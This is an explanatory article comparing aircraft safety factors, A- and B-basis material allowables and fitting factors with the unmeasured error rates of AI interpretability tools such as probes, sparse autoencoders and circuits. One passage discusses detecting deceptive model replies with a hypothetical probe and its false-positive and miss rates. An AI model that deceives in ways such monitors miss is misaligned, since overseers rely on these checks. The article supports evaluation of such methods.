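# Safety factors in aircraft structures and the missing error rates of AI interpretability

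## Strength margins, interpretability methods and the errors to be compared

Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must show a regulator, mostly by calculation, that the structure is strong enough. Engineers work out the loads the aircraft will meet, the stresses those loads cause in each part, and whether the material can withstand them. Any of these steps can go wrong, so the rules require engineers to use deliberately low values for material strength, multiply the loads by a fixed factor, and run physical tests to check the analysis.

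Interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to establish what goes on inside a model. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that training sets automatically. People design the training procedure, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that this determines how a model learns without specifying what it learns. Interpretability researchers therefore examine the weights and the activations, the numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output, to find out what the model represents or how it reaches an answer. Many hope their findings will serve as safety evidence, for instance by exposing deception that is not visible in a model's outputs.

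A stress calculation and a reading of a model's activations are both indirect evidence. When someone uses either to argue that a system is safe, what does anyone know about how wrong it may be?

Aircraft safety margins are only partly based on statistics. Engineers derive material strengths from samples, but the best-known number, the factor of 1.5 on load, is a convention that grew out of flying experience, as Zipay, Modlin and Larsen explain in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. Most interpretability findings come without error rates, but some studies from 2025 and 2026 count how often a method raises a false alarm or misses its target.

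### From expected load to margin of safety

US rules for airliners, published in the eCFR, start from the limit load, the largest load expected in service. A wing may bend a long way at limit load, but it must spring back without harmful permanent deformation. Multiplying the limit load by the factor of safety, normally 1.5, gives the ultimate load. The structure must carry the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing, though it may be left permanently bent and unfit to fly.

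The other side of the comparison is the allowable strength, the most that engineers count on from a part. It is below the material's average strength because eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values* requires enough tests to set design values on a statistical basis. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines the margin of safety as the allowable load divided by the product of the limit load and the factor of safety, minus one. A part with a margin of zero just meets the requirement, with the factor of 1.5 already included.

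Lagace (2002), in *Loads and Design Considerations*, a set of MIT lecture notes, works through the wing of a fighter. The aircraft weighs 30,000 pounds and its limit manoeuvre multiplies that ninefold, to 270,000 pounds. Each wing carries half, so the limit load for one wing is 135,000 pounds and the ultimate load is 202,500. In the example the wing breaks on the test rig at 243,000 pounds:

243,000 ÷ (135,000 × 1.5) − 1 = 0.20

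The wing is 20% stronger than the requirement. Lagace takes the strength from a test and treats the margin as an experimental result. For most parts of an airliner, however, the strength used is a calculated allowable, and any mistake in it carries over into the margin. If an analyst had calculated the 243,000 pounds and the wing's true strength were 20% lower, at 194,400 pounds, the paperwork would still show a margin of 0.20, but the wing would break below its ultimate load. Since that wing could carry 1.44 times its limit load, years of ordinary flying might never reveal the mistake.

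An aircraft has thousands of these margins. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure*, an article for amateur builders, explains that each one applies to a single load condition, a single location on a part and a single mode of failure. A wing panel can have a large margin against tearing and a small one against buckling. If nobody thought of a way the panel could fail, there is no margin for it.

Under the eCFR text, a manufacturer may rely on structural analysis alone only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable, and must test anything else. The text sets no numerical error rate for that reliability. A 2024 rule comes closer to a statistical standard, but only when a system that affects the structure's loads has failed. The factor of safety then depends on how probable the failure was.

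### What interpretability researchers claim to find

The simplest tool is the probe. A researcher collects a model's activations while it processes two kinds of examples, such as true and false statements, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart from the activations alone. If the classifier succeeds on fresh examples, the researcher claims that the activations contain information about that property. This doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues hold that finding out requires interventions, in which researchers alter the activations and watch whether the behaviour changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes probes as useful clues that fall short of a mechanistic explanation.

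A probe finds only what its builder went looking for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to list what is there without choosing in advance. The obvious place to look would be the individual neuron, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores many more features than it has dimensions, so that features must share neurons; Barez and colleagues stress that for large language models it remains a hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It rewrites each activation vector *h* as a sum

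*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a direction from a large learned set and each α is the strength of that direction on the input at hand. Training pushes nearly all the α's to zero, so that a handful of active features must rebuild the original vector. The claim is that these features are units the model itself works with, ideally one concept to each. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, note an awkward fact about them: the concepts that come out depend partly on the data that went into training the autoencoder.

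Features don't come with names, so a person or program has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and write a label for it, such as "words of praise". With millions of features to label, researchers use software for much of this work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes the output of such methods as hypotheses about internal features. "Hypotheses" is the right word, because a label amounts to a claim that the feature is active when the description fits and inactive when it does not, and a person or program that has seen only the strongest examples can easily write a label that is too broad or too narrow.

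Circuits are the most ambitious of these findings. A model's computation is a graph of components that pass information to one another, and a circuit is a part of that graph that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. In a well-known example, two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, together let a model pick up patterns from its prompt. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling its parts, or by checking whether the circuit alone recovers the model's performance on a set of queries. A circuit that passes may still be only one of several routes to the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues list this incompleteness first among the limitations of mechanistic analysis.

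### Counting mistakes

All four kinds of finding can be wrong, and a hypothetical case shows what measuring their error rates would involve. A company's model writes 1,250 replies, 1,000 of them in English. The company has a probe for deception that works only on English text. Investigators know, independently of the probe, which of the 1,000 English replies are deceptive.

| | Deceptive replies | Honest replies | Total |
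|---|---|---|---|
| Probe raises an alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Probe raises no alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the property in which the method reports it, here 95 of 950 honest replies, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of cases with the property in which the method fails to report it, here 10 of 50 deceptive replies, or 20%. The chance that a particular alarm is false differs from both rates. It is 70% here (95 of 135 alarms) because honest replies far outnumber deceptive ones.

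Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour or computation that a method accounts for. The probe covers 1,000 of 1,250 replies, or 80%, and the table has no data on the other 250. For a circuit or a sparse autoencoder, the natural measure is the share of the computation that the finding explains, which is much harder to determine than a count of replies.

These percentages come from samples, so they can be off by chance. A 95% confidence level means that if statisticians computed a range in the same way for each of many samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. The miss rate above, based on only 50 deceptive replies, has a 95% range of roughly 10% to 34%, while the false-positive rate, based on 950 honest replies, has a range of about 8% to 12%. Error rates for rare properties, which include most of the dangerous ones, have wide ranges because investigators have few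 cases to count. Aircraft engineers also use confidence levels when they state material strengths. For example, a B-basis value is a strength that, with 95% confidence, at least 90% of the material exceeds.

All of this depends on sorting the replies into the correct columns, which requires knowing which ones were deceptive without relying on the probe. Engineers, by comparison, can learn a wing's true strength by breaking it.

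### Error and variability

A confidence level accounts for chance in sampling, but not for a mistake that affects every sample alike. Structural engineers distinguish between these two problems. *Effects of Structural Tests on Aircraft Safety* (Acar, Haftka and Kim, 2010) uses "error" for whatever shifts the whole fleet of an aircraft type away from what its designers intended, such as a wrong prediction of the load at which a part fails. It uses "variability" for differences between individual aircraft, such as slightly thinner sheet metal or rougher flying conditions. Quality control reduces variability, while reducing error requires better analysis or a test that checks the analysis against a real structure.

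Testing more samples reduces the uncertainty caused by variability because individual differences cancel out in an average. The uncertainty in the average of *n* measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Acar and colleagues assume that failure stress scatters by 8% from one specimen to another, so the average is uncertain by about 1.1% with 50 small material samples (which engineers call coupons) and by about 0.1% with 5,000. But if the formula engineers use to calculate a finished part's strength from coupon strength overstates it by 10%, testing more coupons won't reduce that error or reveal it. Breaking a few finished parts would test the formula.

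The one exception is when a manufacturer tests too few coupons and gets the average strength wrong. The whole fleet shares that mistake, so Acar and colleagues count it as an error, and testing more coupons reduces it.

Even in this mature field, engineers know little about how large the other errors are. Acar and colleagues remark that data on the probability distribution of errors are very rare. In their own model, they therefore use ranges based on experience, allowing 10% either way for the load calculation and 10% either way for each of two steps in predicting failure, with every value in the range equally likely. *Joint USAF/USN Methodology to Establish the Aircraft Allowable Load Limit* (2022), a bulletin from the US Air Force's Life Cycle Management Center (AFLCMC), gives example calculations in which a 15% error in strength analysis makes structural failure roughly 10 to 100 times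 more probable.

The same distinction applies in interpretability. A probe's score varies a little with the examples sampled, and more examples reduce that variation, but a wrong interpretation can fit any number of examples. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and chooses the masculine form. Researchers find a neuron that drives the choice and want to know whether it responds to doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or to men, which would not. In the toy data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so both explanations fit every sentence and would also fit a million more from the same source. Only a different kind of sentence, about a female doctor or a man in another job, can distinguish them.

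Something similar has happened with a real model. Lee and colleagues describe work by Kissane and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders and used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests. The finding did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text, a failure that more chat transcripts would not have revealed.

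## Material samples and guaranteed minimum strengths

Pieces of the same alloy or composite break at different stresses, and an engineer sizing a wing panel can't break the panel that will fly, so the strength used in the calculation has to come from tests of other pieces. That strength is about the only number in an ordinary margin calculation for which the airliner rules require a stated probability, which makes it the closest thing in structural certification to a reported error rate.

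The rule, section 25.613 of Title 14 of the US federal regulations, sets two levels. If the load passes through a single member whose failure would make the component lose its structural integrity, the rule requires a design value that the material meets with 99% probability and 95% confidence, which engineers call an A-basis value. If other members could safely take up the load of one that broke, the rule requires only a B-basis value, which the material meets with 90% probability and 95% confidence.

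A B-basis value allows up to 10% of the material to be weaker than the stated figure. This doesn't mean that 10% of parts will fail, because a part with zero margin is stressed to its allowable strength only at ultimate load, well beyond anything expected in service. The 95% confidence level accounts for sampling variation, so about one B-basis value in twenty will be too high.

The regulation also allows a manufacturer to use a design value above the statistical minimum if it tests a specimen of each individual item before use and confirms that the item is at least as strong as the design assumes. This "premium selection" relies on a measurement of each item instead of a claim about the material in general. Because every item needs a test, it is hard to imagine using this method for all the parts of an airframe.

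### The price of a small sample

Laboratories pull, squeeze or shear coupons until they break. From *n* coupons an engineer calculates a mean strength x̄ and a standard deviation *s*, which measures the scatter, and takes

design value = x̄ − *k* × *s*

The hard part is choosing *k*. In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, 10% of values lie more than 1.282 standard deviations below the mean. If engineers knew the material's true mean μ and true standard deviation σ, they could set *k* at 1.282 and get exactly the strength that 90% of the material exceeds. But a sample can mislead them about both. The mean may come out too high or the scatter too low, so *k* has to be large enough that

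x̄ − *k* × *s* ≤ μ − 1.282 × σ

holds for 95% of samples. Rearranged, the condition is that (x̄ − μ + 1.282σ) ÷ *s* must not exceed *k*. For a normal distribution, the chance of that depends on the number of coupons but not on μ or σ, so statisticians can work out *k* without knowing anything about the material. Castillo (2026), in *Hexcel M91/IM8-GP 6K ZB Fabric PW 145gsm with 40% RC Material Allowables*, gives an approximation that is accurate to within 0.2% for 16 or more specimens:

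*k* ≈ 1.282 + exp(0.958 − 0.520 ln *n* + 3.19/*n*)

The first term is the factor for a known distribution, and the second is the penalty for having only a sample. For an A-basis value the formula becomes 2.326 + exp(1.34 − 0.522 ln *n* + 3.87/*n*). Take a material whose coupons have a mean strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 8. The formulas, which are slightly rougher at 10 coupons, give these design values:

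| Coupons tested | B-basis value | A-basis value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1 | 67.9 |
| 30 | 85.8 | 75.5 |
| 100 | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| True distribution known | 89.7 | 81.4 |

The material is the same in every row. With 10 coupons, the engineer gives up nearly nine units of strength that the material probably has, because the sample is too small to establish it. The first few dozen coupons recover most of that loss.

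Very small samples give much lower B-basis values. Nettles, in *Allowables for Structural Composites*, a NASA paper, puts the B-basis value from five coupons more than three standard deviations below the mean, which would be about 73 in this example. Nettles also writes that some engineers prefer to take 85% of the average, even from five coupons, and treat it as a B-basis value. Here that shortcut gives 85 instead of 73. It comes from a misreading of a 1987 military specification, which required designers to use 85% of the average or 85% of the B-basis value, whichever was lower, so they needed a proper B-basis value before they could apply the rule. Nettles compared the two methods on data from real test programmes and found that the shortcut mostly gave far too high a figure.

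Done properly, the calculation gives manufacturers a reason to test more coupons, because a part sized by its B-basis strength could carry the same load with about 8% less material if 100 coupons were tested instead of 10. But tests cost money too. Acar and colleagues give the usual number as 30 or more coupons for a B-basis value and about 100 to 300 for an A-basis value.

### Design values without a bell curve

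The *k* formula depends on strengths being normally distributed, and they aren't always. Castillo's procedure is to test the data first against a normal distribution and then against two skewed alternatives, the Weibull and the lognormal. If none fits, a cruder method works for any distribution.

Imagine testing 29 coupons and taking the lowest result as the design value. That value is too high only if all 29 coupons happened to come from the strongest 90% of the material. Each coupon has a 0.9 chance of doing so, and the chance that all of them do is

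0.9²⁹ = 0.047

or just under 5%. The lowest of 29 results is therefore a B-basis value. With 28 coupons the chance would be 5.2%, which is slightly too much. For an A-basis value the same reasoning requires 299 coupons, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495. Larger samples allow an engineer to move up the list, and with 100 results the fifth lowest qualifies as a B-basis value. Nothing in the argument is specific to strength, and the same arithmetic can show how many known cases an evaluator needs to support a claimed detection rate.

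Castillo (2026) uses this method on a 3D-printed polymer in *Stratasys Inc. Additively Manufactured Antero(R) 840CN03 Material Allowables Statistical Analysis Report*. The laboratory pulled apart one set of 32 specimens while they were hot and wet, and their strengths fitted none of the three distributions. The mean strength was 9.386 ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch), and the B-basis value by this method is the lowest result, 8.223 ksi. Wrongly assuming a bell curve would have raised the design value by around 3%, to about 8.5 ksi.

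For A-basis values, the assumed shape matters more. The *Composite Materials Handbook*, the industry's standard reference, accepts an A-basis value from as few as 55 specimens, less than a fifth of the 299 the cruder method needs. But 58% of samples of that size contain no specimen from the weakest 1% of the material. The engineer is then estimating the strength of pieces weaker than any the laboratory broke, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the chosen curve describes them.

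### Five batches of carbon-fibre fabric

Castillo's report on the Hexcel material, a carbon-fibre fabric that comes already impregnated with resin, shows how this works in a full programme. It belongs to NCAMP, a scheme at Wichita State University that publishes material data for many manufacturers to share. Three workshops, two in the United States and one in Austria, made the test panels. NCAMP's representatives inspected the panels and specimens and witnessed the tests. These are the results, in ksi, for pulling the material along one direction of the weave:

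| Condition | Specimens | Mean | Lowest | B-basis value | A-basis value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −65°F (−54°C) | 55 | 162.6 | 106.5 | 140.9 | 125.3 |
| 70°F (21°C) | 55 | 178.3 | 161.3 | 163.6 | 153.1 |
| 180°F (82°C), wet | 58 | 179.5 | 165.1 | 162.5 | 150.4 |

The A-basis value at room temperature is 153.1 ksi, whereas the simple formula would give about 160. It is lower because the 55 specimens came from five batches, and a statistical test showed that the batches differed. Specimens from the same batch resemble one another, so the 55 provide less information than 55 independent specimens would. Castillo therefore separates the scatter within batches from the scatter between them. If the batches were identical, *k* would be the factor for 55 specimens. The more they differ, the closer *k* gets to the much larger factor for a sample of five.

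NCAMP's recommended A-basis value at room temperature is lower still, at 149.3 ksi. Castillo explains that the first specimens of a new material usually vary less than later production will, because suppliers make them within a short period and sometimes from the same raw ingredients. In this programme, two of the five batches share a date of fibre manufacture, and the supplier impregnated three of the five within six weeks. Engineers normally correct for this by raising the measured scatter before they calculate the design value. Scatter below 4% of the mean becomes 6%, scatter between 4% and 8% goes up by a smaller amount, and anything higher stays the same. The room-temperature specimens scattered by 3.7%, so the recommended value assumes 6%. Once the supplier has produced and tested roughly 8 to 15 batches, engineers may use the measured scatter instead. Until then, even this most statistical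 part of the aircraft margin includes an allowance based on experience with other composites.

One of the cold specimens broke at 106.5 ksi, 15% below the A-basis value for that condition. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because an A-basis value limits how much of the material may be weaker than the stated strength, but not how much weaker it may be. If exactly 1% of the material were weaker than the A-basis value, a sample of 55 would include at least one such piece about 42% of the time. However, the specimen was nearly six standard deviations below the mean. If strengths followed a bell curve, a result that low would occur less than once in a hundred million specimens, so ordinary scatter is a poor explanation for it. Castillo marks it as an outlier and keeps it in the calculation.

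NCAMP did exclude some other results, from tests across the weave. Technicians had cut those specimens from fourth-batch panels using a wrong reference edge, so the fibres did not line up with the load. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to describe the material, but the published values then don't apply to a factory that makes the same mistake.

### Beyond the sample

A design value describes the population the coupons came from, and suppliers can change that population by changing how they make the material. Castillo tells aircraft companies to assume that the data do not apply to fabric bought outside the NCAMP specification. A company that wants to use the shared values must first show that its own workshop can reproduce the original properties. Nettles is also wary of borrowing values from a "similar" material, because the strength of a composite depends heavily on the manufacturing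 process.

Acceptance tests on new batches give some protection against gradual change. Castillo uses the enlarged scatter to calculate limits for a sample of five specimens. Their average room-temperature strength must be at least 166.1 ksi, and none may break below 145.5 ksi. Each limit is set to give a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that unchanged material would fail it 1% of the time. The chance of missing a bad batch depends on how much the material has weakened. If a batch's true average had fallen to 166.1 ksi, 7% below the original, it would still pass the test on the average about half the time.

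An untested environment can reduce a material's strength more than a poor batch can. Heat and moisture hardly affected the fabric in tension, but its mean compressive strength fell from 114.5 ksi at room temperature to 83.7 ksi in the hot, wet tests. Castillo's estimate of the A-basis value for compression at room temperature, which 99% of the material is meant to exceed, is 98.4 ksi. All 56 hot, wet specimens broke below that value, the strongest at 95.2 ksi. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to account for temperature and moisture wherever their effects are significant, and Nettles strongly discourages extrapolating from one temperature to another.

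A part's strength also depends on how it fails. Castillo also tested laminates, in which layers of fabric run in several directions. One type had a mean tensile strength of 132.2 ksi at room temperature, but only 61.2 ksi with a hole drilled through it. Stress concentrates around a hole, and tests on plain coupons can't show how much this weakens a part.

Sometimes a change in the type of failure does appear in the data. Technicians tested the same type of laminate, hot and wet, by loading a bolt against the edge of its hole. Two batches failed by bearing, in which the bolt crushes the material, and the third failed by a mixture of bearing and shear. The mean strength was 107.4 ksi, but the batches disagreed so much that the formula gave an A-basis estimate of zero, and NCAMP recommends no value. The disagreement made the problem visible in this case, but coupon results can look consistent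 if every coupon fails in one way and the finished part fails in another.

Engineers therefore also test structural elements, which are larger pieces that carry a more realistic combination of loads, but they test far fewer of these. Acar and colleagues assume 50 coupons but only three elements in their model of failure probability, and they note that in practice engineers may take the lowest element result. Three tests can expose a large error in the predicted strength, but they are a weak basis for a guaranteed minimum. By the arithmetic that justifies 29 coupons, engineers can be only 27% confident that at least 90% of such elements are stronger than the lowest of three results.

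## What the 1.5 load factor and the fitting factor cover

Engineers multiply the load by a factor of 1.5. Unlike material design values, this factor has no stated probability, and engineers still disagree about which mistakes it should cover. The two-sentence rule in Section 25.303 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Factor of safety* (2023), requires a factor of 1.5 on the prescribed limit load unless another rule specifies otherwise, and exempts loads that a rule already gives as ultimate loads. The wording dates from 1970 and gives no reason for the number.

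### How American practice settled on 1.5

In the 1920s, designers used a single load figure for each type of aircraft, the multiple of its weight that the structure had to carry without breaking. No rule distinguished this load from the load that pilots might reach in service. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history written for the US Air Force, reports that engineers generally assumed the breaking load was 2.0 times the service load, based on limited flight data.

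Better measurements undermined that assumption. In 1924 the pilot James Doolittle pulled a fighter up sharply at 162.5 mph and recorded a load of 7.8g, or 7.8 times the aircraft's weight. The fighter was designed for only 8.5g. The Army Air Corps raised the design load for fighters to 12g, but by 1930 a PW-9 built to the new figure had reached 9g. Its design load was therefore only 1.33 times the load recorded in flight.

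The 1930 tests also measured the loads on the PW-9's tail, which reached two-thirds of the design loads. Two reports drew opposite conclusions from this. One assumed a factor of 2.0, under which service loads should stay below half the design load, and recommended raising the design loads. The other assumed a factor of 1.5, which allows service loads of up to two-thirds of the design load, and took the measurements as support. Muller and Schmid point out that each conclusion followed from the assumed factor, and that the data could not establish either value statistically. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, agree that nobody could have justified 1.5 statistically at the time.

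In 1930 the Air Corps had already begun calculating tail loads and adding 50%. In March 1934 it extended the factor to the whole aircraft, and the civil authorities adopted the same minimum that year. The main argument for 1.5 was that aircraft were flying to two-thirds of their design loads without apparent damage. Shanley, an engineer at the civil authority, preferred 1.5 to 2.0 because, in a fighter with a design load of 12g, a factor of 2.0 would have limited pilots to 6g, whereas 1.5 allowed them 8g. The choice did not penalize existing aircraft, because their design loads stayed the same and only the permitted load changed.

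Epstein, who drafted the Air Corps structural specification of 1936, later wrote that the factor began as an opinion about what was representative of service flying. This history provides no formula to copy when setting a safety factor for interpretability.

Other countries used different factors. Ebner (1957), in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*, records factors of 1.8 to 2.0 in Germany, and 2.0 in Britain until 1936, reduced to 1.5 some time later. Montagnon (1944) was still arguing for the lower figure in *The case for factors of safety of 1.5 instead of 2.0*. A larger factor did not always mean a higher strength requirement. For the heaviest types, Ebner gives a German limit of about 2.0g, which becomes 3.6g when multiplied by 1.8, and an American limit of 2.5g, which becomes 3.75g when multiplied by 1.5. The American requirement was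 4% higher despite the smaller factor, so comparing factors means little unless the limit loads are also comparable.

A popular explanation derives the 1.5 from the properties of aluminium. A metal yields, or bends permanently, at one stress and breaks at a higher one. If the breaking stress is 1.5 times the yield stress, a part that only just avoids yielding at limit load will break at about 1.5 times that load, so designing the part not to yield also provides the factor. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012), a NASA review, repeats this account and gives a ratio of 1.5 for 17ST, the common aircraft alloy of the time.

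Muller and Schmid's figures contradict the claim that the 1.5 factor came from the ratio of an alloy's breaking stress to its yield stress. They put the breaking stress of 17ST at 55,000 pounds per square inch and its yield stress at 32,000, which would have given a factor of 1.7. A newer alloy, 24ST, had a ratio of about 1.5, but it came into use after the Air Corps had adopted the factor for tails. Zipay and colleagues list woods, steels and aluminium alloys from early aircraft with ratios from 1.25 to 1.85.

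In 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps engineering centre, seriously considered lowering the factor. He understood it as the ratio of breaking stress to yield stress, and the two were closer together in the newest aluminium alloys. According to Epstein, the branch kept the factor unchanged after hearing that it was tied to the many uncertainties in aircraft design, including fatigue, variations in sheet thickness and inaccurate stress analysis.

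### Which mistakes the factor absorbs

Zipay and colleagues would remove stress analysis from that list. They say the factor covers loads above the limit load, deflections greater than those at limit load, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed. In their view, it does not cover errors in analysis, poor design, scatter in material strength, or manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes.

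Airliners rarely exceed limit load, but Zipay and colleagues list seven that were lost after doing so between 1963 and 1991, six of them in storms or severe turbulence. They also describe aircraft that survived, including a Boeing 747SP that lost an engine over the Pacific in 1985 and fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The people on board felt up to 5g before the crew regained control. The factor of 1.5 can't account for all of that strength. Ebner's comparison gives an American limit of 2.5g for heavy aircraft, which the factor raises to an ultimate load of only 3.75g. Some of the rest probably came from parts with positive margins, or from flying below maximum weight.

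The allowance for thin parts is smaller. An aircraft or spacecraft can have tens of thousands of parts, and analysts save work by assuming a typical thickness for each. For most parts, Space Shuttle rules let them assume a thickness up to 10% above the minimum on the drawing. If a part came out at the minimum thickness, a simple pull would stress it 10% more than the analyst had calculated, and the factor of 1.5 would shrink to 1.36.

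Zipay and colleagues have a strong case for excluding material scatter, because the A-basis and B-basis values already allow for it. Their case for excluding analysis is weaker. Part of their argument is that engineers adopted the factor long before finite element programs, which calculate stresses by dividing a structure into many small pieces, so no portion of it can have been reserved for those programs' errors. But engineers in the 1930s also had to allow for errors in their analysis. The report that favoured 1.5 for tail loads, quoted by Muller and Schmid, describes the extra 50% as an allowance for imperfect materials, approximate analysis and incomplete knowledge of the loads. Zipay and colleagues' list is therefore too narrow as an account of what the factor's early supporters had in mind. It works better as advice to engineers, because margin used up by a careless calculation isn't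 available when the aircraft meets a storm.

Muller and Schmid take the broad view, describing the factor as a margin between the strength an aircraft uses in operation and the strength it has by design. They say its adequacy is always open to question because of unknowns in the loads, the analysis, the materials and the environment. Ebner's list of what the factor covers is similar, starting with inaccurate loads, followed by inaccurate stresses.

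Raju and colleagues focus mainly on analysis. They write that the factor covers uncertainties in how engineers analyse a structure, and that its size depends on how accurately the engineers understand and model that structure. They also say it is not designed to cover uncertain external loads, which is nearly the opposite of what Zipay and colleagues say. Both groups were writing from within NASA. They do agree that no factor can make a design safe if its engineers have misunderstood how it might fail.

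The white paper is not entirely consistent about loads. For the Space Shuttle's external fuel tank, one of the NASA projects it audits, the required factor depended on how well engineers knew the loads. The factor was 1.25 for steady, highly predictable loads and 1.4 for others.

A structure is equally strong whichever account is right, but the accounts differ on how much of the 50% is available for other purposes. If a part has a margin of zero and the analyst has overestimated its strength by 15%, it will break at 1.5 ÷ 1.15 = 1.30 times limit load. On the broad reading, the factor has served its purpose, because the part is still safe at limit load. On Zipay and colleagues' reading, the aircraft has lost two-fifths of its protection against overload without anyone knowing. If the part is also thin enough to raise its stress by 10%, this second error uses up more of the same 50%, and the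 part will break at 1.19 times limit load.

The two readings also lead to different advice about lowering the factor. If it mainly covers analysis, better analysis is a reason to reduce it, and Raju and colleagues recommend studying whether probabilistic methods could justify lower factors. If it mainly covers overloads, engineers would need to justify a lower factor with tighter control of the loads rather than a more accurate stress model. According to Zipay and colleagues, NASA accepted a factor of 1.4 for spacecraft together with safeguards such as launch-day software updates to control the loads during ascent. Comparisons of aircraft structures suggest that going from 1.5 to 1.4 saves only about 4% of structural weight.

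Neither reading includes a measurement of how wrong analyses usually are. Muller and Schmid say that the factor does not readily correspond to a specific level of safety, and that it is hard to judge how much safety would be lost by lowering it from 1.5 to 1.4. AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aeronautical research, later surveyed military authorities. Its report, *Factors of Safety Related to Structural Integrity*, concluded that the approach had proved satisfactory but was far from having a rational basis. AGARD's *Loads and Requirements for Military Aircraft* (1997) adds that the assumptions behind safety factors had stayed essentially the same while load requirements and analysis tools changed.

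Decades of safe flying are good evidence for the whole system of cautious limit loads, low assumed material strengths, tests, inspections and the factor of 1.5. They don't show how much the 1.5 contributed, or how large an analytical error it has had to cover.

### Extra strength instead of a test

Spacecraft engineers have often relied on a larger safety factor to cover errors in analysis instead of testing, because testing every load-carrying part is often impractical. The audit by Raju and colleagues includes Swift, a NASA space observatory, whose engineers used an ultimate factor of 1.4 for hardware they qualified in strength tests and 2.0 for hardware they qualified by analysis alone. Raju and colleagues recommended studying whether untested hardware needs higher factors, and suggested that NASA's standard should give specific guidance.

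Zipay and colleagues reject the idea of a standard "no-test" factor and explain how 2.0 came to be seen as one. Early in the Shuttle programme, some Air Force payloads that had already passed ultimate load tests needed modifications before they could fly. Engineers agreed to certify only the modifications by analysis, using a factor of 2.0. The same number appeared in the requirements for untested parts of the Hubble Space Telescope and the International Space Station, and payload designers came to treat it as a general rule. But there was never much agreement on the figure. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center recommended 2.6 for untested structures, and Skylab's untested launch shroud had a factor of 3.0. The requirements for NASA's later Constellation programme stated that no "analysis-only" factor removes the need for structural testing and that engineers must decide each case individually.

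The arithmetic partly supports both positions. A part calculated to meet a factor of 2.0 will still meet 1.4 if the analyst has overestimated its strength by up to 43%, which is a generous allowance for an imprecise calculation. But if the analyst has misidentified the load's path through the structure or overlooked a way the part can fail, there is no reason to expect the overestimate to stay within 43%.

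Airliner manufacturers generally cannot use a higher safety factor in place of tests. Section 25.303 sets the same 1.5 factor for tested and untested structure, and a separate rule determines when a regulator will accept analysis without new tests.

### Joints

For a few kinds of part, the airliner rules require more strength when evidence is missing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires manufacturers to multiply the 1.5 factor by a special factor wherever a part's strength is uncertain, likely to deteriorate in service, or variable because of how the part is made or inspected. If more than one special factor is relevant, only the highest applies.

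One of these factors applies to fittings, the parts that join one structural member to another. Joints are often the weakest point of a structure. Muller and Schmid quote Shanley's observation that members under tension were almost always critical at their joints, which were generally less than 80% efficient.

Section 25.625 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Fitting factors*, requires a factor of at least 1.15 on any fitting whose strength the manufacturer has not proved in limit and ultimate load tests. The factor applies to the fitting itself, to the bolts or other means of attachment, and to the surfaces where the joined members bear on it. The tests must simulate the actual stresses in both the fitting and the structure around it, so breaking a fitting by itself may not be enough to avoid the factor. When a fitting forms one piece with a larger member, the factor applies up to the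 point where the cross-section becomes typical of that member.

A manufacturer can also omit the fitting factor without testing the particular joint if it makes the joint by an approved practice supported by comprehensive test data. The regulation gives welded joints and continuous joints in metal plating as examples.

Take a joint with a limit load of 100. Its ultimate load is 100 × 1.5 = 150, and if nobody has tested it, the requirement rises to 150 × 1.15 = 172.5. If the allowable strength is 180, the margins of safety are:

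untested: 180 ÷ 172.5 − 1 = 0.04

tested: 180 ÷ 150 − 1 = 0.20

The joint is the same in both cases, but the test has added 16 percentage points to its calculated margin. If its allowable strength were 165, the joint would fall 4% short of the untested requirement but exceed the tested one by 10%, so the manufacturer would have to strengthen it or test it. Testing carries a risk, because if the joint broke at 140, it would have failed to carry its ultimate load, whatever the calculation had predicted.

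An untested joint with a margin of exactly zero has a calculated strength of 172.5, so it can still carry 150 if its true strength is up to 13% lower. The regulation does not state how often untested joints fall further short, so 1.15, like 1.5, is not a measured error rate. It does require manufacturers to give a joint 15% more calculated strength if they have not tested it. A similar rule for interpretability would set a higher standard for findings that nobody had checked against known cases.

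### Castings

The rules for castings go further, with several levels of evidence. Foundries make castings by pouring molten metal into a mould, which can leave hidden flaws. Section 25.621 calls a casting critical if its failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing or seriously injure people on board. These are the main options in the 2024 edition of the Code, where "full inspection" means checking the entire surface by eye and with a penetrating liquid that reveals cracks, and using X-rays or an equivalent method on important internal areas:

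| Type of casting | Minimum factor | Inspection of each casting | Strength tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1.0 | Full | One casting, plus proof of a consistent process |
| Critical | 1.25 | Full | Three castings |
| Critical | 1.5 | Full | One casting |
| Non-critical | 1.0 | Full | Three castings, plus coupons from a sample |
| Non-critical | 1.25 | Full | None |
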